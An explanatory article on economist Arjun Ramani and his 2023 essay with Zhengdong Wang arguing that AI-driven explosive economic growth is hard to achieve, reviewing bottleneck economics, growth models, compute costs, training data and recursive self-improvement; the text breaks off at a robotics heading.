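# Arjun Ramani and the case that transformative AI is hard to achieve

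## Arjun Ramani, his reporting and the essay's claim

Arjun Ramani is an economist who wrote for The Economist from 2021 and then left journalism for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). His main contribution to the debate about AI and the economy is *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay he wrote with Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published it in June 2023. By "transformative" they meant AI that pushes economic growth well beyond its historical rate. They thought it more likely that AI would raise growth about as much as earlier great inventions did.

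In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) describe a very wide range of forecasts on this question. At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% over a decade to American GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year. At the high end, some people find it plausible that world output will grow by more than 30% a year, a rate at which an economy grows 2% in about a month. Growth that fast is roughly what "explosive growth" means in this debate.

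### Career and reporting

Ramani studied economics at Stanford and took a master's degree there in computer science, specialising in AI. He was interested in the economics of AI well before ChatGPT, and helped design a new course on the subject as a student, according to *Arjun Ramani, BA '21, MS '22*, a 2021 profile from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. He also spent a summer in Ghana working on a mobile payment system, and wrote his thesis on how the pandemic changed where people lived and how house prices varied between places. He joined The Economist in 2021 as an intern funded by the Marjorie Deane Financial Journalism Foundation. His early features covered venture capital, economic policy during Covid and a new way to measure how concentrated inflation is, according to the Council for Quality Growth's speaker biography. In 2022 he moved to covering AI.

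The Economist prints no bylines, so readers mostly have to rely on Ramani to say which articles are his. The best documented is "The new tech worldview", because he described reporting it on Jasmine Sun's podcast, in the early 2025 episode *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)*. He started in the summer of 2022, when, he recalled, his editors did not really know what effective altruism was. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they took up the dangers of AI early. Ramani wanted one person to represent effective altruism, one to represent "progress studies", whose followers want to understand and speed up scientific and economic progress, and one to represent the technology industry's political right. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a big funder of effective altruism, declined to talk, and Ramani ended up with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Patrick Collison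 of the payments company Stripe and the investor Joe Lonsdale, plus the older investor Paul Graham as a sort of elder statesman.

He wanted to know whether these men were doing anything new, given that Carnegie and Rockefeller had also founded universities and preached to the public. He came to think that much of it was old. The new parts, he thought, were the reach of the internet, the habit of publishing one's worldview directly, and a venture capital market in which founders need a lofty vision to raise money and hire people. He called this last one "a rational delusion thing". The remark is relevant to the essay, which was written to temper such visions, including Altman's.

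Ramani lists a cover story on the risks of AI on his Effective Altruism Forum profile, without naming it. It is probably The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023), an editorial and a longer report from that April. The editorial starts from an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in building the most advanced systems, and discusses how worried readers should be. Around the same time, Ramani and his colleague Abby Bertics explained in an Economist podcast how large language models work, what risks they pose and what to do about them. The Gradient essay also mentions an article that "one of us", presumably Ramani, had recently written about why people may value things made by humans precisely because they are scarce.

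Later in his time at the paper, Ramani went to India to cover its economy before the 2024 election and co-wrote a six-part special report there. *About Arjun Ramani*, a profile from PD Soros, a graduate fellowship for immigrants and their children, says the posting gave him "a much deeper appreciation for the social and institutional barriers" that slow the adoption of technology. Those barriers also slow catch-up growth, which poorer countries achieve by adopting what richer countries already use.

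Ramani gave Sun a more specific version. He said the United States expanded public schooling early so that an ordinary worker in a second- or third-tier city could use new machines, and he considered India's failure to do the same one of its main failures. Britain has a milder version of the problem. It is at the frontier in biotechnology and AI, but new technology spreads poorly outside London. He thought the progress studies crowd cared too much about invention and too little about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and regions after its invention. Diffusion depends on education and on competition that drives out bad firms, neither of which is glamorous. He added that he had not analyzed where extra effort would do the most good.

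Ramani already held a similar view in June 2023, when he and Wang devoted a third of their essay to institutions and adoption. His reporting in India seems to have strengthened that view.

### What Ramani and Wang claimed

Ramani and Wang were arguing against the strategy of solving intelligence first and then using it to solve everything else, which DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had described as the company's mission. Altman had similarly told investors that OpenAI would build general AI and then ask it how to make money. Both plans draw on an older idea, from the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good, that a machine able to improve itself might set off an "intelligence explosion". Wang worked at DeepMind, so the essay was partly internal dissent. By 2026, though, he had come to expect human-level general AI in his lifetime, according to Jackson Dahl's interview summary, *AI's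 Reluctant Believer*.

Visions of transformative AI usually begin with ability: a system at least as good as people at every economically valuable task. Ramani and Wang define it by its observed economic impact instead. Their worry about task lists is that the real world may require tasks nobody has thought to put on the list. Productivity growth gets round the difficulty, because it rises only when a technology actually does useful work. (The term can mean output per hour worked or output per unit of all inputs. They do not specify, and when they come to numbers they switch to GDP per person.)

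Under this definition, an AI that proved famous theorems and wrote most of a company's software would not count as transformative until its effects reached the national accounts, so one could call AI transformative only in hindsight. The two authors also set no exact threshold, so it is unclear by how much, or for how long, growth would have to exceed 3%. And they use the word a bit loosely, since they grant early on that AI can be "transformative" in the way the internet was, though the internet was not transformative by their own definition.

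Their case has three parts. First, they argue that AI's hardest problems limit its effect on the economy, because when some essential work speeds up and the rest does not, the slow part holds back the total (economists call this the Baumol effect). Second, they list what AI could not yet do in 2023, with robotics near the top of the list. Third, they suppose the technology keeps improving anyway and ask how laws, institutions and habits would affect it. They want readers to consider the hurdles together, because clearing a few may achieve little.

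Ramani and Wang say that they assembled other people's arguments, and they often refer the reader to the originals. David, a user who shared the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "pretty shallow" but thought most of its lines of thought were worth following up. Ramani replied cheerfully that David's title, which included the word "shallow", was better than his and Wang's.

Ramani and Wang's favourite comparison is the steam engine, which was also a general technology because it turned coal into motion for almost any purpose. They use it to answer people who expect explosive growth, who often say that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is general. Ramani and Wang imagine a nineteenth-century industrialist concluding from steam that the end of history was near. Steam did make the world unrecognisable, but trend growth in the leading economy never passed 3%. The comparison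 works well against a case based only on generality, but less well against one based on self-improvement, because steam engines could not design better steam engines. Ramani and Wang accept that in some growth models the economy accelerates without limit once machines automate innovation, so the dispute depends on whether AI can do that.

They also say that neither they nor the economic literature has ruled out explosive growth. Their stated aim is to "temper your expectations". Breakthroughs may come tomorrow or not for a very long time.

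They use the same reasoning to argue that the pressing harms from AI are present or near ones, such as bias and misuse, because an AI that escaped human control would have to overcome the same obstacles as one that transformed the economy. This seems to me the weakest step in the essay.

An AI would not need to speed up housebuilding or gain the medical profession's acceptance to help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid.

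### The 3% baseline

The essay's argument starts from the historical fact that the trend growth rate of GDP per person in the frontier economy has never exceeded 3% a year. GDP per person is total output divided by population, so if output grows by 4% and population by 1%, it grows by about 3%. The trend rate smooths out booms and recoveries, and growth in single years can be higher. The frontier economy is the one with the most advanced technology. The claim is limited to it because countries behind the frontier can grow much faster for a while by copying.

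The gap between 3% and 30% yearly growth is easy to underrate because growth compounds. An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years | After 25 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 19 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times | about 250 billion times |

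The past may not count against the second row, because growth has accelerated before, and by a lot. The economist Benjamin Jones explains why this is certain even though the old data are poor, using an argument from the development economist Lant Pritchett. People below some level of income starve. American income per person is now about 100 times that level, so if it had always grown at 3% a year, it would have been at the starvation line only about 156 years ago. Since people were alive long before that, growth must have been close to zero for most of history.

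Jones made the point in a review of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Davidson had reasoned that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise, to 30%, has some precedent. Jones objected that the multiple depends almost entirely on which ancient growth rate one picks. If the starting rate was 0.03%, growth has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the multiple is infinite, which would make any future growth rate look precedented. Measured in percentage points, growth has risen by about 3 whichever starting rate one picks, and nobody has ever seen it rise by anything like 30.

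Davidson answered well by imagining two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. The one who reasons like Jones says that 3% would be crazy because growth has only ever risen by 0.3 points, and he turns out to be wrong. Davidson also proposed fixing the multiple by counting only growth rates that lasted while the world economy doubled several times, which excludes arbitrarily tiny rates. But he agreed that the objection had some force and said he would rely less on the tenfold argument.

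Jones and Davidson came closer to agreeing on how long the growth could last. Jones found sustained 30% growth very extreme, but thought 30% for a decade or so was more plausible. They still disagreed about where the growth would happen. Davidson suggested that AI could raise everyone to the consumption of today's rich. Jones replied that this is catch-up growth, a different problem, in which bad government and corruption keep countries from using technology that already exists. Ramani's later experience in India is relevant to this problem.

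Ramani and Wang's first footnote calls this exchange probably the best countercase to their essay. That is generous, and a little odd, since Jones is mostly on their side. His percentage points are a better guide than Davidson's multiples, but neither is strong evidence because there has been only one great acceleration to learn from. The 3% record is a sensible default, so the burden of proof is on people who predict 30%, but the record can't show whether they will be right about AI.

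### What Ramani has said since

Ramani is now at MIT, where he studies technological change and innovation. He appears not to have said publicly since 2024 whether he still stands by the essay. The closest evidence of his current view is his early 2025 conversation with Sun, in which the essay does not come up. He said there that "we've learned that the fast takeoff scenarios are not likely to happen", where a fast takeoff means a sudden leap from roughly human to far superhuman AI. He nonetheless favoured going "full steam ahead" with AI, and he praised Britain's AI Safety Institute for monitoring the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

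He also described his research into AI's uneven abilities. AI is already superhuman at some things and much worse than people at others, a pattern many call the "jagged frontier", and he wanted to model the different dimensions of ability separately. In the 2023 essay this unevenness is the main obstacle, because whatever AI does badly holds back the rest. By 2025 he also saw a benefit in it. If people keep an advantage in some kinds of work, they and the machines can specialise and trade as two countries do, and AI hurts wages less than it would if it matched humans exactly at no cost.

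Ramani went further and said that the most growth comes from AI that is good at what humans are bad at, since it opens up new tasks and industries. That fits a footnote in the essay, where he and Wang borrow a thought experiment from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson in which ancient Greeks have automatons for every job they knew, from herding sheep to making pots, yet still live far worse than people do today. His claim is harder to reconcile with the essay's argument that AI must transform every essential sector before growth can take off. Both can be true if AI that transforms only some sectors brings a lot of growth but not explosive growth. That depends on how much the slow sectors hold back the fast ones.

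## How bottlenecks limit growth

Ramani and Wang explain how slow sectors limit growth by imagining an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. AI speeds up writing but not construction. Think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings, so as writing gets cheaper, people spend a growing share of their income on buildings, and growth depends increasingly on how fast builders work. They suggest in The Gradient that making writing 100 times faster may only double the size of the economy.

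This is the Baumol effect, which the economist William Baumol first described in the 1960s. He and William Bowen used the example of a Schubert string quartet, which needs four players no matter how productive everyone else becomes.

### Where the doubling comes from

The essay gives no formula for its doubling, only a footnote saying that the exact figure depends on demand. A standard formula reproduces it. Let W be the output of writing and C the output of construction, both equal to 1 at the start. Total output is then

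Y = [0.5·W^r + 0.5·C^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

The number s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one good replaces the other. Below 1, the scarce good limits the total. If s is 0.5, then r is −1, and raising W to 100 gives Y = 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5) = 1.98. The result changes a lot with s:

| Elasticity s | Output after writing speeds up 100 times |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
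| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | about 30 |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real economy. They also depend on the assumption that the writers keep writing. If writers can retrain as builders, output at s = 0.5 is highest when about one worker in eleven still writes, and it rises by a factor of 3.3. With infinitely fast writing, it would rise by a factor of 4, because everybody would be building.

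The think-piece economy has a maximum size, but this does not by itself limit its growth rate. Doubling over ten years means growing about 7% a year, more than twice the 3% record, and quadrupling means about 15%. The economy could grow very fast for a while and then slow down.

There is good historical evidence that bottlenecks limit growth. Benjamin Jones points out that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine, yet agriculture has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of percent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones making a similar point about computing: a desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth stayed near 2% throughout.

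Ramani and Wang also cite Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, who found in historical American data that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed overall productivity growth. In their example, better engine software and safety sensors don't improve a car much if batteries, drivetrains and tires fail to keep up. All of this shows that bottlenecks have held growth back while machines took over work gradually, but not what would happen if machines took over most work in a decade or two.

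### Bottlenecks in research

A faster supply of new ideas could raise growth for much longer than faster writing could, so people who expect explosive growth put much of their hope in automated research. But research also has steps that depend on one another. Drawing on a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, Ramani and Wang argue that automating most research tasks is very different from automating all of them. In their example, a scientist summarizes papers and then pipettes fluids into test tubes. If AI does the summarizing, somebody still has to do the pipetting before there can be another paper.

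Ramani and Wang compare this to a limit in parallel computing that they call Gustafson's law, but computer scientists usually call it Amdahl's law. Gustafson's law is the more hopeful observation that people with more processors take on bigger jobs. Under Amdahl's law, if a share p of a job runs N times faster, the whole job runs 1/((1 − p) + p/N) times faster. If half the job runs 100 times faster, the whole job runs 1.98 times faster. This matches the result for the think-piece economy because the two formulas are identical at s = 0.5.

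The economist Matt Clancy compares modern invention to a class project in which nobody can leave until everyone has finished. Ramani and Wang quote his conclusion that without full automation "we get no acceleration at all". By Clancy's own account elsewhere, that is too strong. In *The Great Inflection?* (Asterisk magazine, June 2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated explosive growth, and Clancy explained the Aghion model in words. In his example, innovation gets harder, so every research task needs 1% more hours each year. Machines also take over 1% of the tasks each year, and the people they displace move to the remaining ones. The two changes cancel, and growth stays at 2%.

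On this account, a century of automation only kept growth from falling. Growth takes off if machines eventually do every task, or if they take over tasks much faster than 1% a year. Partial automation can therefore accelerate growth for a while, which the essay's quotation leaves out.

### The case for explosive growth

Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent, starts from a difference between people and software. A population can grow by a few percent a year at most, but once an AI can do a job, a company can run as many copies as it has chips for. His full case, set out with Ege Erdil in the review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), combines copying with an old idea about increasing returns. Doubling all the workers and machines should double output even if nobody invents anything. But some of those workers do research, and everybody can use a new idea at once, so output more than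 doubles. The extra output pays for more AI workers, and the loop continues.

In their model, output is Y = A·K^β, where A is the stock of ideas and K is everything that investment can add to, including AI workers. Ideas get harder to find, which weakens the feedback loop. Using earlier estimates for the American economy, they put the return to research effort at 0.32, and at that value growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. If doubling every physical input doubles output, β is 1, so scarce land or energy could lower β somewhat without preventing growth from accelerating.

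They also find that growth could pass 30% a year without any new ideas if an AI as productive as an average American worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saved a fifth of its output. The $15,000 comes from 2023 chip prices and a guess that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second. If the brain performs 10^16, which is also within the range of estimates, they concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices.

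Ramani and Wang could accept nearly all of this. The models assume that AI replaces people across the economy, and the essay grants that growth might accelerate in that case, but Ramani and Wang doubt the assumption. Davidson's report and the Asterisk debate came before the essay, which cites both, so they don't answer it directly. Erdil and Besiroglu address the bottleneck argument in general, but their view of what happens when people keep some of the work does bear on the essay's argument.

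Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that AI can do an unlimited amount of most tasks, while humans still do a share f. If all other resources move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−s)), where s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a tenth of tasks left and s = 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. An economy growing 30% a year takes about 17 and a half years to grow that much, so automation over two decades would produce close to explosive growth. If automation took 80 years, growth would average only about 6% a year.

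Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find a much smaller gain. If AI handled a third of the economy, roughly all cognitive work, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. Their formula, (1/f)^(s/(1−s)), is similar to Erdil and Besiroglu's, but Jones and Tonetti leave the freed workers and machines where they are.

| Share of work AI can't do | Elasticity | Gain if resources stay put | Gain if they all move |
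|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 1/10 | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

The differences in this table account for most of the apparent disagreement. Benjamin Jones and Davidson had a smaller version of this disagreement in 2021, when Jones said that infinite productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by 50% and Davidson said it would raise output fourfold. Davidson used an elasticity of 2/3. Jones didn't state his, but a 50% increase implies about 0.37 if resources don't move between tasks.

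Nobody knows the right elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu take a range of 0.45 to 0.87 from studies of how easily machines replace labor. But Jones and Tonetti show that this elasticity differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can choose which tasks to automate, so the range may not apply. The elasticity may also change as AI improves. *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI automation, uses a single constant for it and calls this approach "quite simplified".

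In the Asterisk debate, Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow growth, an objection that doesn't depend on any one parameter. Crops need time to grow, an apprentice robot may learn no faster than a human one, people like live concerts, and drug trials have to wait for diseases to progress. Besiroglu replied that a society with vastly more research effort would find ways around the delays. It could launch a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, or replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would also target whatever was holding up growth, since its price would be rising.

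But as Clancy answered, that incentive has existed for a century, and growth did not rise. Besiroglu thought that earlier machines each automated only a few tasks and forced firms into expensive reorganizations, whereas a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI can do most of what people do, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. The historical evidence favors Clancy. Besiroglu's reply depends on the AI really being that general, but it is very strong if so.

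### Newer models

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that 87% of the growth in output per unit of all inputs after 1950 would not have occurred if American businesses had automated no further tasks. In their projections, growth reaches only 2.5% in 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks.

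In the slower scenario, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not AI eventually automates everything. We could therefore learn little from decades of ordinary growth about whether an explosion was coming.

The measurement is shaky, though. Jones and Tonetti mark their paper as preliminary, and they got their history of which tasks were automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, an approach they call "heroic". When they halve the automation rate the tool reported, the minimum yearly advantage of machines over workers falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

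In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other research sectors. This produces a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this outcome if automation moves quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the literature, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automating research alone may not be enough.

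Other recent work supports Ramani and Wang's argument. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", his term for bottlenecks. He adds that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner, because someone who breaks one link can damage the whole chain. That counts against the essay's claim that the same obstacles stand in the way of both catastrophe and economic transformation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking as the last weak link. If AI does 99% of the work and people must still verify it, the remaining 1% limits how fast the work gets done.

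### Are the hurdles "stronger together"?

Ramani and Wang say that bottlenecks make the obstacles to AI "stronger together than they are apart", and that clearing all of them is "a combinatorially harder problem" than clearing some. One reader objected online that the essay starts with an easily defended claim, that several hurdles might exist and nobody can yet dismiss them, and moves to one that is much harder to show, that each hurdle would block transformative AI and so AI must clear them all. Ramani and Wang replied that their hurdles may overlap, but that any real hurdle could hold back growth by itself, and that promising inventions have disappointed before because they cleared only some of the hurdles they faced.

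The reply restates the theory of bottlenecks without showing that the listed items are bottlenecks. Some might not be, since Ramani and Wang admit that AI may not need to solve every open research problem they mention, and a problem that AI can work around isn't a bottleneck.

Overlap between hurdles also matters more than they allow. Suppose there are five hurdles and AI has an 80% chance of clearing each. If the chances are independent, the probability that AI clears all five is 0.8^5, or about 33%. If the hurdles are one problem in five forms, so that AI clears either all or none, the probability is 80%. Multiplying the chances can therefore make a likely outcome look unlikely when the same obstacle is counted several times.

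The obstacles are presumably partly linked. A system that learned from far less data would help with robotics, tacit knowledge (the know-how people haven't written down) and scientific judgment all at once. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly warn that several of the objections they list depend on the same unknown elasticity. Treating those objections as independent overstates the chance that at least one of them blocks explosive growth.

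When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, removing the last bottlenecks brings most of the gain, which is another sense in which "stronger together" is right. In the table above, at an elasticity of 0.5 with resources free to move, automating half of all work multiplies output by 4, and going from half to nine-tenths multiplies it by another 25. This helps explain why impressive AI might do little for growth at first. It also means, as Besiroglu argued against Clancy, that growth could jump when the last bottlenecks go, because earlier improvements that had been of little use would start to raise output.

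### Could AI automate AI research?

Ramani and Wang most often heard the reply that AI would soon automate AI research, improve itself very quickly and then clear the remaining hurdles. They called this "a narrow path to tread". They said that many of the hurdles they had described apply to AI research too, and that even very intelligent machines would not be enough to automate all research and development, let alone the whole economy.

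The first half of that answer now looks weaker than the second. AI research happens mostly on computers, so it largely avoids the physical work and licensing rules that slow other industries, but it does need chips for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, and their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, extra researchers can make up for the shortage. In the model that accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is about zero, so a huge staff of AI researchers would achieve little without more chips.

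People can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that progress slows if the share of research that only humans can do shrinks too slowly. AI must also get cheaper to run, so that the number of AIs doing research can grow.

Ramani returned to the question in September 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper on AI that improves AI, written with eight other economists and researchers (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They find that progress would keep accelerating with no additional staff or chips if the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. They put the return at about 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year,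 and the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The effect of capability on research effort must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true average further below 15%. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so the latest few points may have added considerably more than 9% each.

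Evidence from inside the AI laboratories is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic publication in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compare how well Claude and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, so the figure is better evidence of rapid adoption than of results.

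In tests that Anthropic and OpenAI published alongside recent models, the models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems, which looks very much like a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the improvements AI makes to algorithms may soon run into diminishing returns.

AI already does some AI research, despite the hurdles Ramani and Wang listed, but based on the 9% estimate, the feedback still seems too weak to sustain itself. This also doesn't settle the second half of their answer, which covers everything outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output, and they show that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. They think this is the more likely outcome in the near term, with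 breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields move slowly.

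## Technical obstacles and tacit knowledge

Bottlenecks matter only if some tasks stay hard for AI. In their essay in The Gradient, Ramani and Wang listed six possible obstacles: computing power, training data, the limits of current algorithms, the need for human feedback, physical skill, and knowledge that nobody has written down. Three and a half years later, the obstacles to building better language models look much smaller, but those involving physical skill and unwritten knowledge have shrunk less.

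### Computing power

Ramani and Wang wrote that another tenfold increase in the size of training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, would take "hundreds of billions of dollars more spending on hardware". They relied on SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry and thought such spending impractical.

One reader replied online that this was false. Training GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on their biggest training runs at the time. The essay's table lists a cost of $28 billion for a run about 600 times larger than GPT-4's.

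Ramani and Wang replied that the figure needed more context, because SemiAnalysis had assumed a run lasting three months instead of two years. The shorter run does explain a lot, since finishing eight times sooner takes eight times as many chips, and a company has to buy them all even if it needs them only briefly. If chips last four years, doing $28 billion of computing in three months requires roughly $450 billion of hardware. But that hardware would provide a 600-fold increase, and Ramani and Wang had written about a tenfold one.

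The tenfold increase has since happened. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with GPT-4 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 | tens of millions of dollars |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 times | $490 million |
| The $28 billion run in the essay's table | 1.3 × 10^28 | about 620 times | $28 billion |

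Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4 by multiplying an estimated 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The estimate of hours is based largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different.

Ramani and Wang were talking about buying hardware, though, so data centers are the fairer comparison. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 of the chips in that calculation. At full capacity, it could supply Grok 4's chip-hours in about two weeks and ten times as many in five months.

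Chips also do more computation per dollar, as another reader predicted in 2023. Dror Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, while the number of operations has risen 24-fold.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training runs behind released models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold each year. The quarterly figure amounts to about $40 billion a year, which would become $640 billion in two years if that growth continued. Ramani and Wang were probably right that money would become a constraint, but they expected it far too early.

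They also told the first reader that even if companies managed another hundredfold increase, scale alone would not guarantee the particular abilities that transformative growth needs. Grok 4 is some evidence for this. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that its rivals had.

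### Data and algorithms

Ramani and Wang repeated a warning from Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality text might run out by 2026. One possible solution was synthetic data, which is text generated by models to train other models. Shumailov and colleagues had found that training on such data can make models worse over successive generations. Each model reproduces common patterns more faithfully than rare ones, so the next model trains on fewer rare cases, and the loss accumulates.

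The first reader pointed to several projects in which synthetic data had worked and expected the trend to continue. Ramani and Wang called the problem wide open and suggested testing it by training a very small model on a very small dataset, using that model to double the dataset, and seeing whether the next model is any better. They doubted it would be, because the first model would add nothing that wasn't already in the data.

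That objection is sound for plain copying, but developers found a way to add information. They have a model try many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, and a program checks the answers. Training then strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model still writes the text, but the checker shows which attempts succeeded, and the number of attempts is limited mainly by computing power.

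This method, a kind of reinforcement learning, also made one of the essay's footnotes outdated. Ramani and Wang thought developers could fully benefit from either massive training on existing text or learning by interaction, but not yet from both. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 combined the two in 2024, at least for problems with checkable answers. Wang wrote in his annual online essay, *2024 letter* (2024), that reports of AI's demise from a lack of data were "greatly exaggerated".

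According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding this training at its current rate for only another year or two before running short of computing power. Progress has shown little sign of slowing so far in 2026.

The essay doubts claims about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the suddenness often comes from how researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's score is p^10, so steady improvement in p can look like a sudden jump in ability. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 35%, and at 0.99 it reaches 90%.

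Ramani and Wang took this as a reason not to expect surprises. But many jobs are judged in the same all-or-nothing way. A tax return with one wrong step in ten is of little use to an employer. So even if AI improves smoothly in the laboratory, it could become useful rather suddenly.

They also found it "telling" that OpenAI did not plan to train GPT-5 for some time, and guessed that the company had come to prefer human tinkering to scale. GPT-5 arrived in 2025, and Epoch AI found that it improved on GPT-4 by a wide margin, as GPT-4 had on its predecessor. People were disappointed mainly because OpenAI had released so many models in between. The guess about tinkering was better, given how much of OpenAI's computing went to experiments.

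The 2023 doubts about current methods look most dated in mathematics. In 2026 AI models proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Ordinary use of AI in mathematics also spread quickly. Tara Abrishami reports in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

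Mathematics is also an unusually favorable case for AI, because a computer can check a proof. Ramani and Wang wrote in 2023 that having a clear benchmark is itself a good sign that AI will beat it, and they worried instead about work for which nobody can write a benchmark.

### Human feedback

Companies also train models on people's judgments of which answers are better. Ramani and Wang expected this to keep humans in the process and so limit it to human speed. Millions of people were already labeling data, and The Verge had quoted an engineer who paid up to $300 for one example of a Socratic dialogue.

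Ramani and Wang disagreed most sharply with their reader over Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to criticize and rewrite its own answers according to a written list of principles. An AI then compares pairs of answers and chooses the better one, as human raters used to do. Ramani and Wang stressed that the method's developers wanted to make human supervision as effective as possible, not to remove it. The reader thought they had misunderstood the method, whose main attraction, in his view, is that it gets good data with far fewer people. He added that developers have political reasons not to say they are removing human supervision.

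Ramani and Wang answered with the theory of bottlenecks, arguing that needing fewer humans matters less than needing none. They added that safety researchers were unlikely to let machines take over a task as serious as judging a debate between two AIs. But the reader pointed out that the original proposal for such debates included training a model to predict the human verdict, so that it could judge most of them.

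In theory, too, the need for human work doesn't really support the case that transformative AI is hard to achieve. Under Amdahl's law, cutting the human share of the work from 1% to 0.01% raises the maximum speed-up from 100 times to 10,000 times. Some human contributions also don't grow with the amount of training. For example, a company can write its principles once and apply them to a billion answers.

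For mathematics and code, automatic checks now do much of the work of human raters. People still write problems and decide what to test. In his *2024 letter*, Wang even suggested that AI researchers do research only when they choose an evaluation, and spend the rest of their time "just optimizing a number". Humans remain involved, as the essay predicted, but a few of them can direct an enormous amount of training.

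### Robotics and acting in the world

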